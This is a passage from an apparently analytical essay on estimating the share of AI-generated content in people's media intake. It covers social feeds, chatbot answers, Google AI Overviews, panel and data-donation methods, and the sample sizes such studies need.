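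An established user's feed depends much more on that person's habits. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used test accounts and found that TikTok's main feed changes with users' signals. Marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to see less of a topic, but once the accounts stopped doing so, the topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. Someone who dislikes AI videos may therefore have to keep rejecting them.

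How much AI slop people see also depends on interests that have nothing to do with AI. If Kapwing's category figures carried over to feeds, a person who watched only fashion and fitness would see about 1.5% AI slop, and a person who watched only science, health and history would see about 34%.

Measuring what new accounts see reveals little about how much of all viewing on a platform is AI-generated. If new accounts made up 2% of all viewing on TikTok and 59% of what they saw was AI-generated, they would contribute 1.2 percentage points to the overall share. The other 98% of viewing could contain any amount of AI-generated content, so on this evidence alone the overall share could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

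The 59% figure is still informative about what TikTok promotes. TikTok says it fills a new feed with popular content for a broad audience until it learns what the user likes. If that happened here, many AI videos were already popular, which a count of uploads could not show. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* notes that Kapwing has a commercial interest in human-made video and that its reviewers' judgments were subjective. Bias could affect the count of low-quality compilations more than the count of videos with obviously AI-generated visuals, but Kapwing doesn't give separate figures for the two.

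### Do AI posts get more engagement?

Converting a supply share into an exposure share requires *r*, the ratio of average views in the earlier formula. Studies of feeds have mostly used reactions and comments in place of views. By these measures, AI posts do about as well as other posts or slightly better.

Wu and colleagues compared LinkedIn posts by the same author. When a post scored 0.1 higher on the AI scale from 0 to 1, it got 1.5% more reactions and comments. At that rate, a post scoring 1 would get only about 16% more than a post scoring 0. If *r*, the exposure of an AI post relative to a human-written one, were 1.16 and AI posts made up 20% of all posts, they would make up 22.5% of exposure.

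AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links, and both traits are associated with more engagement on LinkedIn. Post length explained about 60% of the association between AI assistance and engagement, links explained 34%, and explicit requests to comment, share or follow explained about 5%.

The 16% is only a rough substitute for *r*, partly because it is based on reactions. Wu and colleagues also compared posts by the same person, whereas *r* compares all AI posts with all other posts. If people with small followings use AI more, AI posts could get fewer views overall even though each author's AI posts do slightly better than their other posts. Finally, the study analysed the logarithm of engagement, which describes typical posts well but gives little weight to the rare hits that account for much of what people see.

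La Cava and colleagues compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of AI and human comments on Reddit in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. They found a consistent difference in 26, and AI comments scored higher in 25 of those. Ten of the cases come from r/relationship_advice, where an AI comment would outscore a human one in about 64% of random pairings, ignoring ties. But seven come from r/teenagers, where the early AI flags are doubtful, and the AI comments were longer in every type of community.

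Stanusch and colleagues found that TikTok users sent AI videos to others about 1.15 times as often as non-AI videos. They sampled only videos in the top search results, so their data can't show how many AI videos failed to attract any audience.

AI posts do far better relative to human-made ones than AI tracks do on music services. One reason is Deezer's policy of not recommending AI tracks. Another may be that listeners often choose music by artist, while a feed shows people unfamiliar material they have not asked for. On LinkedIn, *r* may have fallen since the study's data ended in February 2026, because the company announced measures to discourage AI content in May 2026, according to 404 Media.

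### View counts without a total

Kapwing used YouTube's public view counts to find the most popular AI channels. In October 2025 it checked the 100 top trending channels in every country for ones that posted AI slop. It found 20 in Pakistan, 14 in Egypt, 11 in South Korea and 9 in the United States. The 11 South Korean channels had 8.45 billion views in total. One Indian channel, Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations, had 2.07 billion views from just over 500 videos, or around 4 million per video.

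These figures show that AI videos can reach enormous audiences, but not what share of views they account for, because Kapwing doesn't report how many views the other channels in each list had. A Korean channel's views may also come from anywhere in the world, especially if its videos need no translation.

A ranking of the most viewed items would be even less useful for estimating how much of Facebook's Feed is AI-generated. Each quarter, Meta lists the 20 most viewed posts, links, pages and web domains in the US Feed, excluding ads. The top 20 domains received about 0.3% of Feed views in the first quarter of 2026, and Meta says that its most viewed content in general accounts for a small fraction of all views. Even if every listed item were AI-generated, the AI-generated share of the rest of the Feed would remain unknown.

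Other company disclosures have the same weakness. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, according to Kapwing, but the figure comes without the total number of videos or any view counts. Stanusch and colleagues cite a TikTok report to EU regulators that gives a much lower figure of over 4 million AI videos labelled within a year. Growth probably doesn't explain a gap this large. The smaller figure may cover only labels that TikTok applied itself.

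Fortune (2026) reported that LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day and prevented "billions" of other automation attempts within a couple of months. People never saw those items. Meta says the amount of content people generated in its Meta AI app tripled in a year, but Social Media Today points out that Meta launched Vibes, its AI content feature, during that time. A tripling from an unknown base doesn't show how much of an ordinary Facebook or Instagram feed is AI-generated.

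The best estimate for Instagram is therefore still the one from hashtag searches in June 2025. None of these studies sampled Pinterest, but counting the AI labels in its recommendations and correcting the count as described earlier would give a rough figure.

*Synthetic Politics* (2025) ran detectors on political posts on X from the 2024 US election campaign and classified 12.3% of images and about 1% of texts as AI-generated. A tenth of the users who shared images posted 80% of the AI ones. These are shares of what was posted, not of what people saw. False positives alone could explain the figure for images, since the visual detectors that Yu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 12% of real photographs on average.

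### Billions of generated videos

People generate far more AI videos than anyone could watch in a feed. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau et al., 2026) estimates how many in order to calculate the environmental impact. Six providers publish counts that add up to about 6.2 billion videos a year, including 3.8 billion from Grok Imagine, the chatbot Grok's generator. Allowing for services without public counts, the paper puts the 2026 total at 6.2 to 9.5 billion.

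Most of these videos probably have almost no audience. A person may generate ten versions of a clip and post one, or send it to a single friend. Before OpenAI's video app Sora closed, Coignion and colleagues also recorded 3.3 million videos in its public feed over 54 days. That rate amounts to 22 million a year, or about 0.4% of the 6.2 billion. The number of private videos Sora's users made is unknown.

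The total number of generated clips is a poor measure of how much AI-generated video people watch. If the clips average 8 seconds, playing all 6.2 billion once would take about 14 million hours. If people watched Bandar Apna Dost's videos for an average of 24 seconds per view, they have spent the same amount of time on that one channel. Both averages are assumptions, but with any reasonable values, a few popular channels account for as much viewing time as a huge number of clips that nobody shares.

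The volume of AI-generated video could double without changing what people see. It could also stay flat while AI's share of feeds rises, if platforms recommend the existing AI videos more. Estimating intake therefore requires data on views.

### The data that would settle the question

Researchers lack a random sample of views. If a platform drew 10,000 views at random from its logs, including views in its phone apps, and recorded how long each one lasted, researchers could classify the posts and calculate both the exposure share and the intake share. At a share of 20%, the sampling error would be less than one percentage point either way. Classification errors would be much larger, so the platform would also need to supply the original files, with any watermarks and provenance records, instead of the compressed versions that users see.

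A platform could also do the counting itself, as Deezer does for music. It would run a detector on everything people watch and publish the share of viewing time spent on flagged items. To correct this figure, outsiders would need the detector's error rates and a way to check those rates.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to such data. It applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X, LinkedIn and Pinterest.

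The first covers data that anyone can see, such as public posts and their view counts. Platforms must give qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofit organisations, access to these data without undue delay. A researcher with a random sample of public posts and their view counts could estimate the exposure share directly, although the few posts that get very many views would make the estimate unstable. Public view counts also don't show who watched or for how long.

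The second kind covers internal data, which could include a random sample of views. A researcher must apply to the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is Ireland for all seven platforms. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can protect the data. The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025.

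The research must also help to detect or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or assess what platforms do about them. A study of AI content in feeds can probably meet that condition. The Act lists clear marking of deceptive synthetic media among the measures platforms can take against such risks, and Stanusch and colleagues report that TikTok and Instagram already acknowledge AI content as a systemic risk. A study that measures exposure to AI music or harmless AI cartoons might have more trouble qualifying.

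A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. Records of what a recommendation system showed to whom are close to the core of a platform's business, so companies have a reason to make the second objection. Any results would describe only viewers in the EU, and the AI share could be quite different in countries where platforms recommend other material.

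## Chatbot answers and AI search summaries as part of intake

Studies of web pages or feeds miss the AI text that people read in ChatGPT's replies and in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google has placed above many of its search results since 2024. These answers aren't published as pages or posts that a study could collect. If someone later pastes an answer into a blog, a crawl can pick up the blog page but doesn't record that the person read the original answer.

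AI answers are easier to measure than web pages in that their origin is known. A researcher doesn't have to run a detector on a ChatGPT reply, so the calculation doesn't need to account for a detector's sensitivity and specificity. It does need to include how many answers a person gets, how long they are and how much of each the person reads. There are small exceptions where much of the text is human-written, such as a reply that quotes a human source at length or returns the user's own paragraph with the spelling corrected.

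### Whether to count them

The case for leaving AI answers out is that readers know they asked a machine. Someone who types a question into a chatbot has chosen the source, whereas someone who lands on an AI-written travel guide usually has no idea who wrote it. Chatbot answers are therefore irrelevant to a study of how much AI text people read without knowing it. Some chatbot output is also hardly information. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into asking, where the user wants information; doing, where the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task; and expressing, where the user wants neither. A person who has ChatGPT draft a cover letter will read the draft, but it would be odd to say that the draft informed them.

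This argument is weaker for search summaries, because people get them without asking. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, argue that many people may not realise a machine wrote the answer. They did not test this, and Google labels the text "AI Overview".

AI answers arguably count as intake because they replace pages people would otherwise have read. In the hypothetical day described earlier, moving 20 minutes from web pages to a chatbot raised the AI share of online time from 26% to 38%. The table shows two other ways to treat the chatbot's answers.

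| Treatment of AI answers | Original day | After moving 20 minutes to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as AI-generated intake | 26% | 38% |
| Left out altogether | 20% | 20% |
| Counted as intake but not as AI-generated | 18% | 15% |

The person takes in more AI text after the move, but the second measure stays the same and the third falls. That seems a good reason to count AI answers in any estimate of intake. A study concerned with deception can also report the figure without them.

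AI answers can also differ from their sources. Xu and colleagues broke Google's summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages the summary cited. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve.

It is less clear how much reading AI answers replace. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used home-computer browsing records from more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. Households that started using ChatGPT cut their browsing mainly in categories a chatbot can replace, such as search and news, and spent more time on leisure sites. The records exclude phone browsing.

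Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found a seemingly opposite result in *Beyond Search*. After people started using chatbots, they visited a wider range of websites and temporarily used search engines more. Most chatbot use happened alongside a search. Both findings could hold if people visit more sites but spend less time on news and search, so I don't think either shows that a minute with a chatbot replaces a minute of reading elsewhere.

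Website traffic data fits better with the view that chatbot answers replace visits to other sites. According to Similarweb's *AI Search Trends*, visits to chatbots kept rising while the visits they sent to other sites stayed flat, so people mostly read the answer and stop there.

### How often search summaries appear

The most reliable figures on real searches come from browser records that 900 US adults shared for March 2025. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* reports that 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that 18% of their Google searches produced one. The median summary had 67 words, and the longest had 369.

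Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same records and counted 91,121 visits to Google search pages, or about 3.3 per person per day. If 18% of those visits showed a 67-word summary and people read every summary in full, the average panelist read about 39 words of AI summary a day, which takes around ten seconds. This estimate is rough, partly because the Pew team identified which searches produced summaries by rerunning them in April, and Google may have shown the panelists something different in March.

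Summaries have become more common since then, but estimates for 2026 vary widely. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 queries trending in the US. Peec AI, which sells AI search tracking, based *How often Google AI Overviews appears* on 500,000 prompts. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives figures from Similarweb and Semrush, two firms that track web traffic and search.

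| Source | Queries | Date | Share with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Searches by 900 US adults | March 2025 | 18% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Peec AI | The company's set of prompts | April 2026 | 86.7% |
| Search Engine Roundtable, from Similarweb | All queries | July 2026 | about 43% |
| Search Engine Roundtable, from Semrush | All queries | July 2026 | about 48% |

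The mix of queries explains much of the spread. In Xu and colleagues' data, 64.7% of questions produced a summary, compared with 9.5% of other queries. The overall rate of 13.7% therefore implies that only about 8% of the queries were questions. If half had been questions, the same system would have produced summaries for 37% of queries. Trending queries are a poor stand-in for everyday searching, and a marketing firm's prompts are probably worse. Both kinds of sample also count each query once, however many people type it.

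Similarweb's 43% is the most plausible of the 2026 figures for ordinary searching. Search Engine Roundtable reports that the figure rose from about 15%, which is close to what Pew Research Center found in 2025. At 43%, with the same number of searches and summary length, daily intake would be about 95 words instead of 39.

Google also offers AI Mode, in which people search by conversation. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data for October 2026, and that the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January. AI Mode's answers may well be longer than the search summaries, so they could add more words to people's intake than its share of searches suggests.

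### What summaries do to clicks

In the March 2025 records, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without.

Google objected that the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. Summaries may tend to appear on searches that would have led to few clicks anyway, such as simple factual questions. Chapekis and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that accounts for the length and wording of each query and for each person's habits. For short queries, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary appeared, almost the same ratio as in the raw figures. The model cannot rule out other differences between the searches.

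Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%. The experiment involved 1,000 users over two weeks, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). Xu and colleagues also cite an estimate that the summaries reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* explains that such estimates are likely to be too low for searches that showed a summary, because many readers of English Wikipedia were outside the US, the click records mix Google with other search engines, and only some queries produced a summary.

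The fall in clicks may be slowing. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), a marketing agency's analysis of 53 brands up to February 2026, found that click rates were levelling off after the agency had predicted a further decline. Google now shows site owners the clicks they get from AI Overviews and AI Mode (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*), which should make such claims easier to check.

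Search summaries raise the AI share of a searcher's reading by adding AI-written text and by reducing visits to pages that people mostly wrote. Suppose a person reads 250 words of each page they click on. Over 100 searches without summaries, 15 clicks bring 3,750 words. With summaries, 8 clicks bring 2,000 words, and the summaries contain about 6,700. AI's share of that reading is 77% if the person reads every summary in full, and 50% if they read only 30% of the summary text. This estimate leaves out the short extracts under each link and any pages that people reach later by another route.

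### The *Washington Post* experiment

One experiment measured both the AI answers people saw and the articles they opened. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (September 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues analysed a test that the *Washington Post* ran on its own site from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The newspaper assigned 37,561 readers to one of two groups when they first used the site's search box. The 26,639 in the control group saw an ordinary list of articles. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles from the newspaper's archive.

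From their first search onward, readers in the AI group received an average of 1,953 words in answers and opened articles, compared with 1,710 in the control group. AI answers made up about 126 of those words, or 6.5%. The answers reduced article reading by 18% per search, but readers in the AI group searched 29% more often, so the articles they opened contained 6.8% more words in total than those the control group opened.

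The 6.5% counts every word of every article that readers opened, but people don't read that much. Readers spent about 0.149 seconds on an article page for each word it contained, so they would have had to read 400 words a minute to finish. At the 240 words a minute used earlier, the average reader in the AI group could read about 1,290 words in the 323 seconds they spent on article pages. Readers had ample time for the AI answers, with 0.861 seconds on the search page for each answer word. If they read all 126 answer words, the AI share is about 9%.

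The share depends even more on the unit. Lee and colleagues' main measure counts an answer as equal to an article.

| Unit | AI answers, per reader | All, per reader | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and articles, each counted as one item | 1.04 | 2.48 | 42% |
| Seconds on article and search pages | up to 109 | 490 | up to 22% |
| Words, at 240 a minute for articles | 126 | 1,418 | 9% |
| Words, counting articles in full | 126 | 1,953 | 6.5% |

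The 109 seconds include time readers spent looking at links on the same page, so 22% is a maximum. All four figures are based on the assumption that people wrote the articles.

They also describe only people who used the search box on one newspaper's site, and only what those people did there afterwards. A reader who went straight from the home page to an article would have seen no AI answer. On Google, an AI answer competes with pages from many publishers, and the extra searches that kept *Post* readers opening *Post* articles might not lead Google users to read any articles.

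### How many people use chatbots, and how much

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Sacra, which researches companies for investors, reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry gave the same number for ChatGPT on 2 November. Such totals can include people who use OpenAI's other products. When OpenAI announced its first billion users, the figure covered all its AI products, including its programming tool Codex, according to CTV News.

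Figures for messages are older. By mid-2025, more than 700 million weekly users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 3.6 each, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a marketing company's page, says OpenAI has not disclosed a newer daily figure. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) says people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it, so 3.6 is more likely to be too low than too high, although the average would have fallen to 2.1 if daily messages had stayed at 2.5 billion while users grew to 1.2 billion.

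Other counts use visits or sessions, which are hard to convert into amounts of reading because a session can be one question or an hour of work. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* puts visits to the websites of AI tools at 9.5 billion a month, from 655 million visitors. Southern's (2026) *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* covers a report that counts 76 billion sessions a month, eight times as many, perhaps largely because it includes phone apps.

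Minutes of use would be a better measure, but OpenAI's public comparison is only relative. In 2026 the company said that people spent four times as much time in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined.

### Words read per user per day

The number of words can still be estimated from messages by multiplying four quantities, but data exist for only the first two.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
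| Messages per weekly user per day | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Share whose answers count as information | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Words per answer | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Share of each answer that the user reads | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| **Words read per day** | **about 50** | **about 380** | **1,500** |

The central value of 75% is the approximate share of requests left after excluding writing and coding. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that writing made up 21% of requests and coding 4.6%, while practical advice was the largest category at 28.1%. This division is crude because some people request a piece of writing in order to learn from it. The answer lengths, the share read, and the count of one answer per message are assumptions.

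At 240 words a minute, reading 380 words takes a little over a minute and a half, and reading 1,500 takes about six minutes. The person in the invented day, who reads chatbot answers for ten minutes, is therefore a heavy user. Under the central assumptions, someone who sends 20 messages a day would read about 2,100 words, which takes nearly nine minutes.

An average over all adults is lower, since many don't use chatbots every week. In a poll by Epoch AI, about 35% of registered US voters had used ChatGPT in the past week. If that held for all adults, the central estimate would be about 130 words per adult per day. Adding a quarter for other chatbots, based on OpenAI's comparison of time spent, gives about 165. That addition may be too small, because 24% of the same voters had used Google's Gemini. Search summaries would add up to 95 more, for a total of up to about 260 words, or roughly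 a minute of reading out of the hours people spend with media each day.

The total could easily be three times as large or a third as large. Answer length has the widest range of the four assumptions. It is also the easiest for chatbot companies to settle, since they already know how many words they send.

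## Recording what individual people see

The estimate of 380 words a day multiplies averages from separate sources, so it may not describe any actual person. Recording what particular people see would avoid that problem. The design has five steps:

1. Choose people at random from the population and persuade them to take part.
2. Record every item that reaches their screens or speakers, and for how long.
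3. Classify each item as AI-generated or not.
4. Add up the time people spent on AI-generated items and divide it by the time they spent on all items.
5. Report that share with a margin of error that allows for both sampling and misclassification.

If 1,000 people spend a total of 4,000 hours looking at screens in a day, including 300 hours on AI-generated items, the intake share is 7.5%. No published study appears to have completed all five steps. Recording what people see is a large part of the difficulty, because every method misses something important.

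| Method | Web pages | Phone apps | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing meter | Addresses only, so researchers fetch the text later | At most, which app is open | Yes |
| Browser extension | Content as displayed | Nothing | If the extension logs it |
| Data donation | Little | A list of items, which researchers fetch later | Often |
| Screenshots | Content as displayed | Content as displayed, without sound | Yes, in fixed steps |

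### Browsing meters and Pew's 2025 study

A browsing meter is software that logs the web address of each page a person opens, along with the time and length of the visit. People who agree to run it form a *metered panel*. Pew Research Center's study of March 2025, the source of the search-summary figures in the previous section, used KnowledgePanel Digital, a panel run by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos recruits from the US postal service's list of mailing addresses, so its panel should resemble the adult population better than a group of volunteers. Members install a tracking app on a phone, tablet or computer. In one month, 900 of them made 2,457,176 visits to 1,107,424 web addresses, or about 88 visits per person per day.

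The logs contained no page text, so Pew Research Center fetched it separately, mostly between 7 and 11 April, one to six weeks after the visits. It obtained text for 87% of the addresses. The team skipped email and calendar pages, pornography and known malware, and some other pages no longer responded.

Even the text researchers obtained was not always what the panelist had seen. A news site's home page has different headlines three weeks after a visit. Software that requests a page without logging in can't retrieve a subscriber's article or a member's feed. Pew's software also missed pictures, sound, video and any text that a page loads with scripts.

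The study counted Google results pages with an AI summary and pages that mentioned AI, which it found by searching for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "artificial intelligence". About 7% of visits were to a page with at least one of the terms, but this does not measure how much AI had written, because the terms don't show who wrote a page. The count would include a reporter's article about the chip company Nvidia but leave out an AI-written recipe that never mentions AI. According to Pew Research Center, the study counted many of the social media pages only because Facebook's sidebar linked to the company's AI tool.

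The study also covered only web browsers, on devices that panelists had registered. It therefore missed phone apps and most work computers.

Even a much larger panel can have the same gaps. The Comscore panel that Blank and colleagues used covers only home computers, and it identifies the machine rather than the person using it. Comscore drops visits shorter than three seconds and ends a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, while Pew removed only visits of zero seconds. Such rules affect any estimate weighted by time, because an unattended open tab could count as many minutes of reading.

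### Running a detector over browsing logs

Pew Research Center has since run Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl, so it already has a suitable detector. Applying it to a panel's logs would take several further steps.

The researchers would need to fetch pages within hours of the visit and separate the main text from menus and notices. They would also need error rates for the pages people visit, because Open Pangram's false positives are most common on well-connected sites. They could estimate the false positive rate by running the detector on pre-2022 archived copies of the panelists' most-visited sites, weighting each site by the time panelists spend there.

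The researchers would need only the length of each chatbot reply, but a conversation's web address doesn't contain the reply. Rerunning the request, as Pew did to recover search summaries, would not work for a private conversation.

The researchers would also have to report the time they could not classify. Suppose they can fetch the text for 60% of browsing time, and AI-written pages account for 10% of that. AI-generated text then takes up between 6% of all browsing time (if none of the rest is AI-generated) and 46% (if all of it is). Pew's 13% of missing addresses probably understates the share of time that cannot be classified, because people spend a lot of time on feeds and chatbots, which have only a few addresses.

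### Browser extensions

A browser extension can read a page as the person sees it, even after they log in, so researchers don't need to recover the text later. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial, with 664 desktop users, of an extension that hid posts and comments above a set toxicity level on several platforms. Scoring posts as people scroll is therefore feasible for hundreds of people over weeks, and a researcher could score them for AI text instead of toxicity.

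Pangram's extension already records what individual people see. Its volunteers were not a representative panel, and its overall AI share of 13.8% depends on which platforms they used. About a third of the posts came from LinkedIn and 36.7% from Reddit, according to PPC Land. If a tenth had come from LinkedIn and about three-fifths from Reddit, with the same AI share on each platform, the overall share would have been about 9%.

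Rutgers University's *Social AI Feed Detector* comes closer to a panel study. The extension, last updated in June 2026, is for people enrolled in a study of their X and LinkedIn feeds. When a post of at least 250 characters comes into view, the extension sends the text to Pangram's detector and saves the score, along with the time, the participant's code and the post's public counts of views, likes and comments.

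The team has not yet published results, but these records could support estimates that Pangram's totals can't. The participant codes would let the researchers calculate an AI share for each person and count a post each time someone sees it. The view counts would give a direct estimate of *r*, the ratio of views between AI posts and others.

The extension also shows participants the detector's verdict in a badge on each post. Someone who learns that a contact posts AI text may start to skip or mute that contact, so the study could change the feeds it is measuring. Hiding the verdicts would avoid this.

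In *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues had 366 people use a browser tool to mark the videos in their own feeds that they considered political. Marking would work less well for AI-generated videos, because viewers often mistake realistic ones for real footage. Saving each video's address would help more, because researchers could then look at the account behind it.

All these tools run in browsers, so they miss what people see in phone apps.

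### Data donation

In a data donation study, people ask a platform for a copy of their own records and pass it to researchers. EU data protection law gives people a right to such a copy. The platform keeps these records itself, so they can include what people view in its phone app.

For *SILC*, a paper about delivering short videos more efficiently, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) collected the TikTok histories of 100 users between November 2023 and September 2024, paying $15 for each. The histories listed each video, when the person saw it and for how long. Participants saw an average of 332 videos a day, which would run for just over two hours at the median video length of 23 seconds.

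The histories contained 3.9 million different videos, but Masood and colleagues could retrieve details for only 2.65 million. Some of the others had disappeared from the platform. Missing videos could bias an estimate of the AI-generated share, because platforms delete spam accounts, many of which may post AI videos. If 5% of the retrievable videos and 15% of the missing ones were AI-generated, the true share would be 8.2%, but a researcher who counted only the retrievable videos would report 5%.

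Researchers could reduce the loss by collecting donations every week and checking the videos immediately. They would need to classify only a random sample, because the donated list already gives the total number of videos and the viewing time.

Music histories would suit this method too. A listener could donate a list of the tracks they have played on any service, and researchers could ask Deezer, which tags AI tracks, to check the list for AI music.

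### Screenshots and screen recording

The Screenomics project, led from Stanford University, uses software that takes a screenshot every five seconds while a participant's device is in use and sends it, encrypted, to the researchers. A participant who uses a phone for four hours in a day produces 2,880 screenshots.

Screenshots taken every five seconds cover every app, including private ones that no platform would let researchers study. They also weight content by time on screen, because an item that stays up for a minute appears in 12 screenshots, while one that someone swipes away may appear in none. The share of screenshots that show AI-generated content therefore directly estimates the AI-generated share of intake on that device.

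Classifying the screenshots is the hard part. A screenshot has no signed record, and it captures one frame of a video without sound, so an AI voice over real footage would go unnoticed. A phone screen may show fewer than the 50 words that Open Pangram needs, so software would have to join consecutive screenshots of the same article. Recording the screen continuously would add motion and sound, but it would produce far more data and also capture the voices of people on calls.

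None of these methods automatically covers all of a person's devices. Someone may read on a work laptop, scroll on a phone and watch television. A study could try to install a recorder on each device, or could combine separate sources on the time spent on each.

### Who takes part and what researchers keep

Each method is a burden on participants, and many refuse or drop out. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* shows how quickly the number of participants can fall.

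In a 2025 paper, researchers invited 1,590 people who had completed a survey to donate their TikTok data. Of these, 430 signed up but 203 never returned, so at most 227, or 14% of those invited, donated. The paper attributes the losses mainly to privacy concerns, though the wait for TikTok to prepare the file may also have put people off. *Investigating Usage of TikTok for Information and Advice-Seeking*, a study by Ur, Bryson and Jennings at the University of Chicago, asks participants to save a link so that they can return when their file is ready.

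Many people who are willing to donate their data do not finish the process. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study in which about 80% of people were willing to donate but only a third of those succeeded, roughly 27% overall. People who trusted the researchers were more likely to finish. In another study it cites, TikTok users were less likely to finish than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram, so an estimate covering all four platforms could underweight TikTok.

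Pew's panel lost fewer people, but its members had already agreed to install a meter. Of the 1,254 people who answered a pilot survey in November 2023, 1,102 were still in the metered panel in March 2025, 992 agreed to let Ipsos share their individual records, and 900 were active that month. Pew weighted the results to match the population on age, education and other traits, including how often people use the internet and whether they do volunteer work. The weighting corrects for dropouts only to the extent that those traits predict what people see.

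A larger sample doesn't fix this kind of bias. If the 27% who finish see 5% AI content and everyone else sees 8%, the true share is 7.2%, but the study's estimate will be about 5% however many people it invites. Age is an obvious possible source of this bias. None of Masood and colleagues' donors was over 44, and *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) had too few older people among its 6,325 participants. According to its title, transparency, money and data use matter when asking people for their data.

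Researchers can protect participants' privacy by removing sensitive material before it leaves the device, or by classifying items on the device and sending back only each item's score and viewing time. But without the text, researchers can't later run a better detector or measure how often the first one was wrong. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full content of a small random sample of items and only the scores for the rest.

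Participants also can't consent on behalf of the people whose posts and messages they see. The Rutgers extension stores the public names of people whose posts appear in a participant's feed, and a screenshot may contain a friend's private message.

### How many people and how many items

Suppose the true AI share is 5% and a researcher wants an estimate within one percentage point, 95% of the time. If every item came from a different person, the number of items needed would be

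n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e² = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

In a real panel, each person contributes many items, and those items resemble each other. If one of a person's posts is AI-generated, the next is more likely to be as well, because the same contacts and the same recommendation software supply both. Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if AI items are spread across people at random, and 1 if each person sees either only AI items or none. With *m* items per person, the number of people needed is

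people = 1,825 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

Nobody has published a value of ρ for AI content, but Pangram's results suggest that it is not tiny. About 26% of scanned LinkedIn posts and 4.4% of Reddit posts were AI-generated, so if half a panel read only LinkedIn and half only Reddit, ρ would be about 0.09 from that difference alone.

| Items classified per person | People needed if ρ = 0.05 | People needed if ρ = 0.2 |
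|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,825 | 1,825 |
| 10 | 265 | 511 |
| 50 | 126 | 395 |
| 332 (a day of TikTok) | 97 | 370 |

Beyond about 50 items per person, extra items hardly reduce the margin of error. At ρ = 0.2, a day's videos from Masood and colleagues' 100 donors would give a margin of about 1.9 percentage points, and six months' would give almost the same. It is better to spend money on recruiting more people than on classifying more of what each person sees.

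The table assumes that every participant counts equally. Pew's margin of error for its 900 panelists is 4.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a simple random sample of 900, so weighting reduced the panel to the equivalent of about 400 people. With the same loss, a study would need about 890 people instead of the table's 395, and a panel the size of Pew's would be just large enough. Weighting by viewing time raises the number further, because heavy users then count for more. A study comparing age groups would need a sample of this size in each group.

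None of this accounts for detector errors. When the AI share is low, a one-percentage-point error in the detector's assumed specificity can shift the estimate by more than the sampling margin.

### What panels showed about fake news

Researchers faced a similar question after the 2016 US election, when fake news stories had drawn more shares and reactions on Facebook than the top real ones. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) linked voter records to 16,442 Twitter accounts. They estimated each person's feed from a random sample of posts by the accounts that person followed, and counted political posts that linked to outside websites. They classified a link as fake news if it led to one of 300 sites that published fabricated stories or lacked proper editorial checks.

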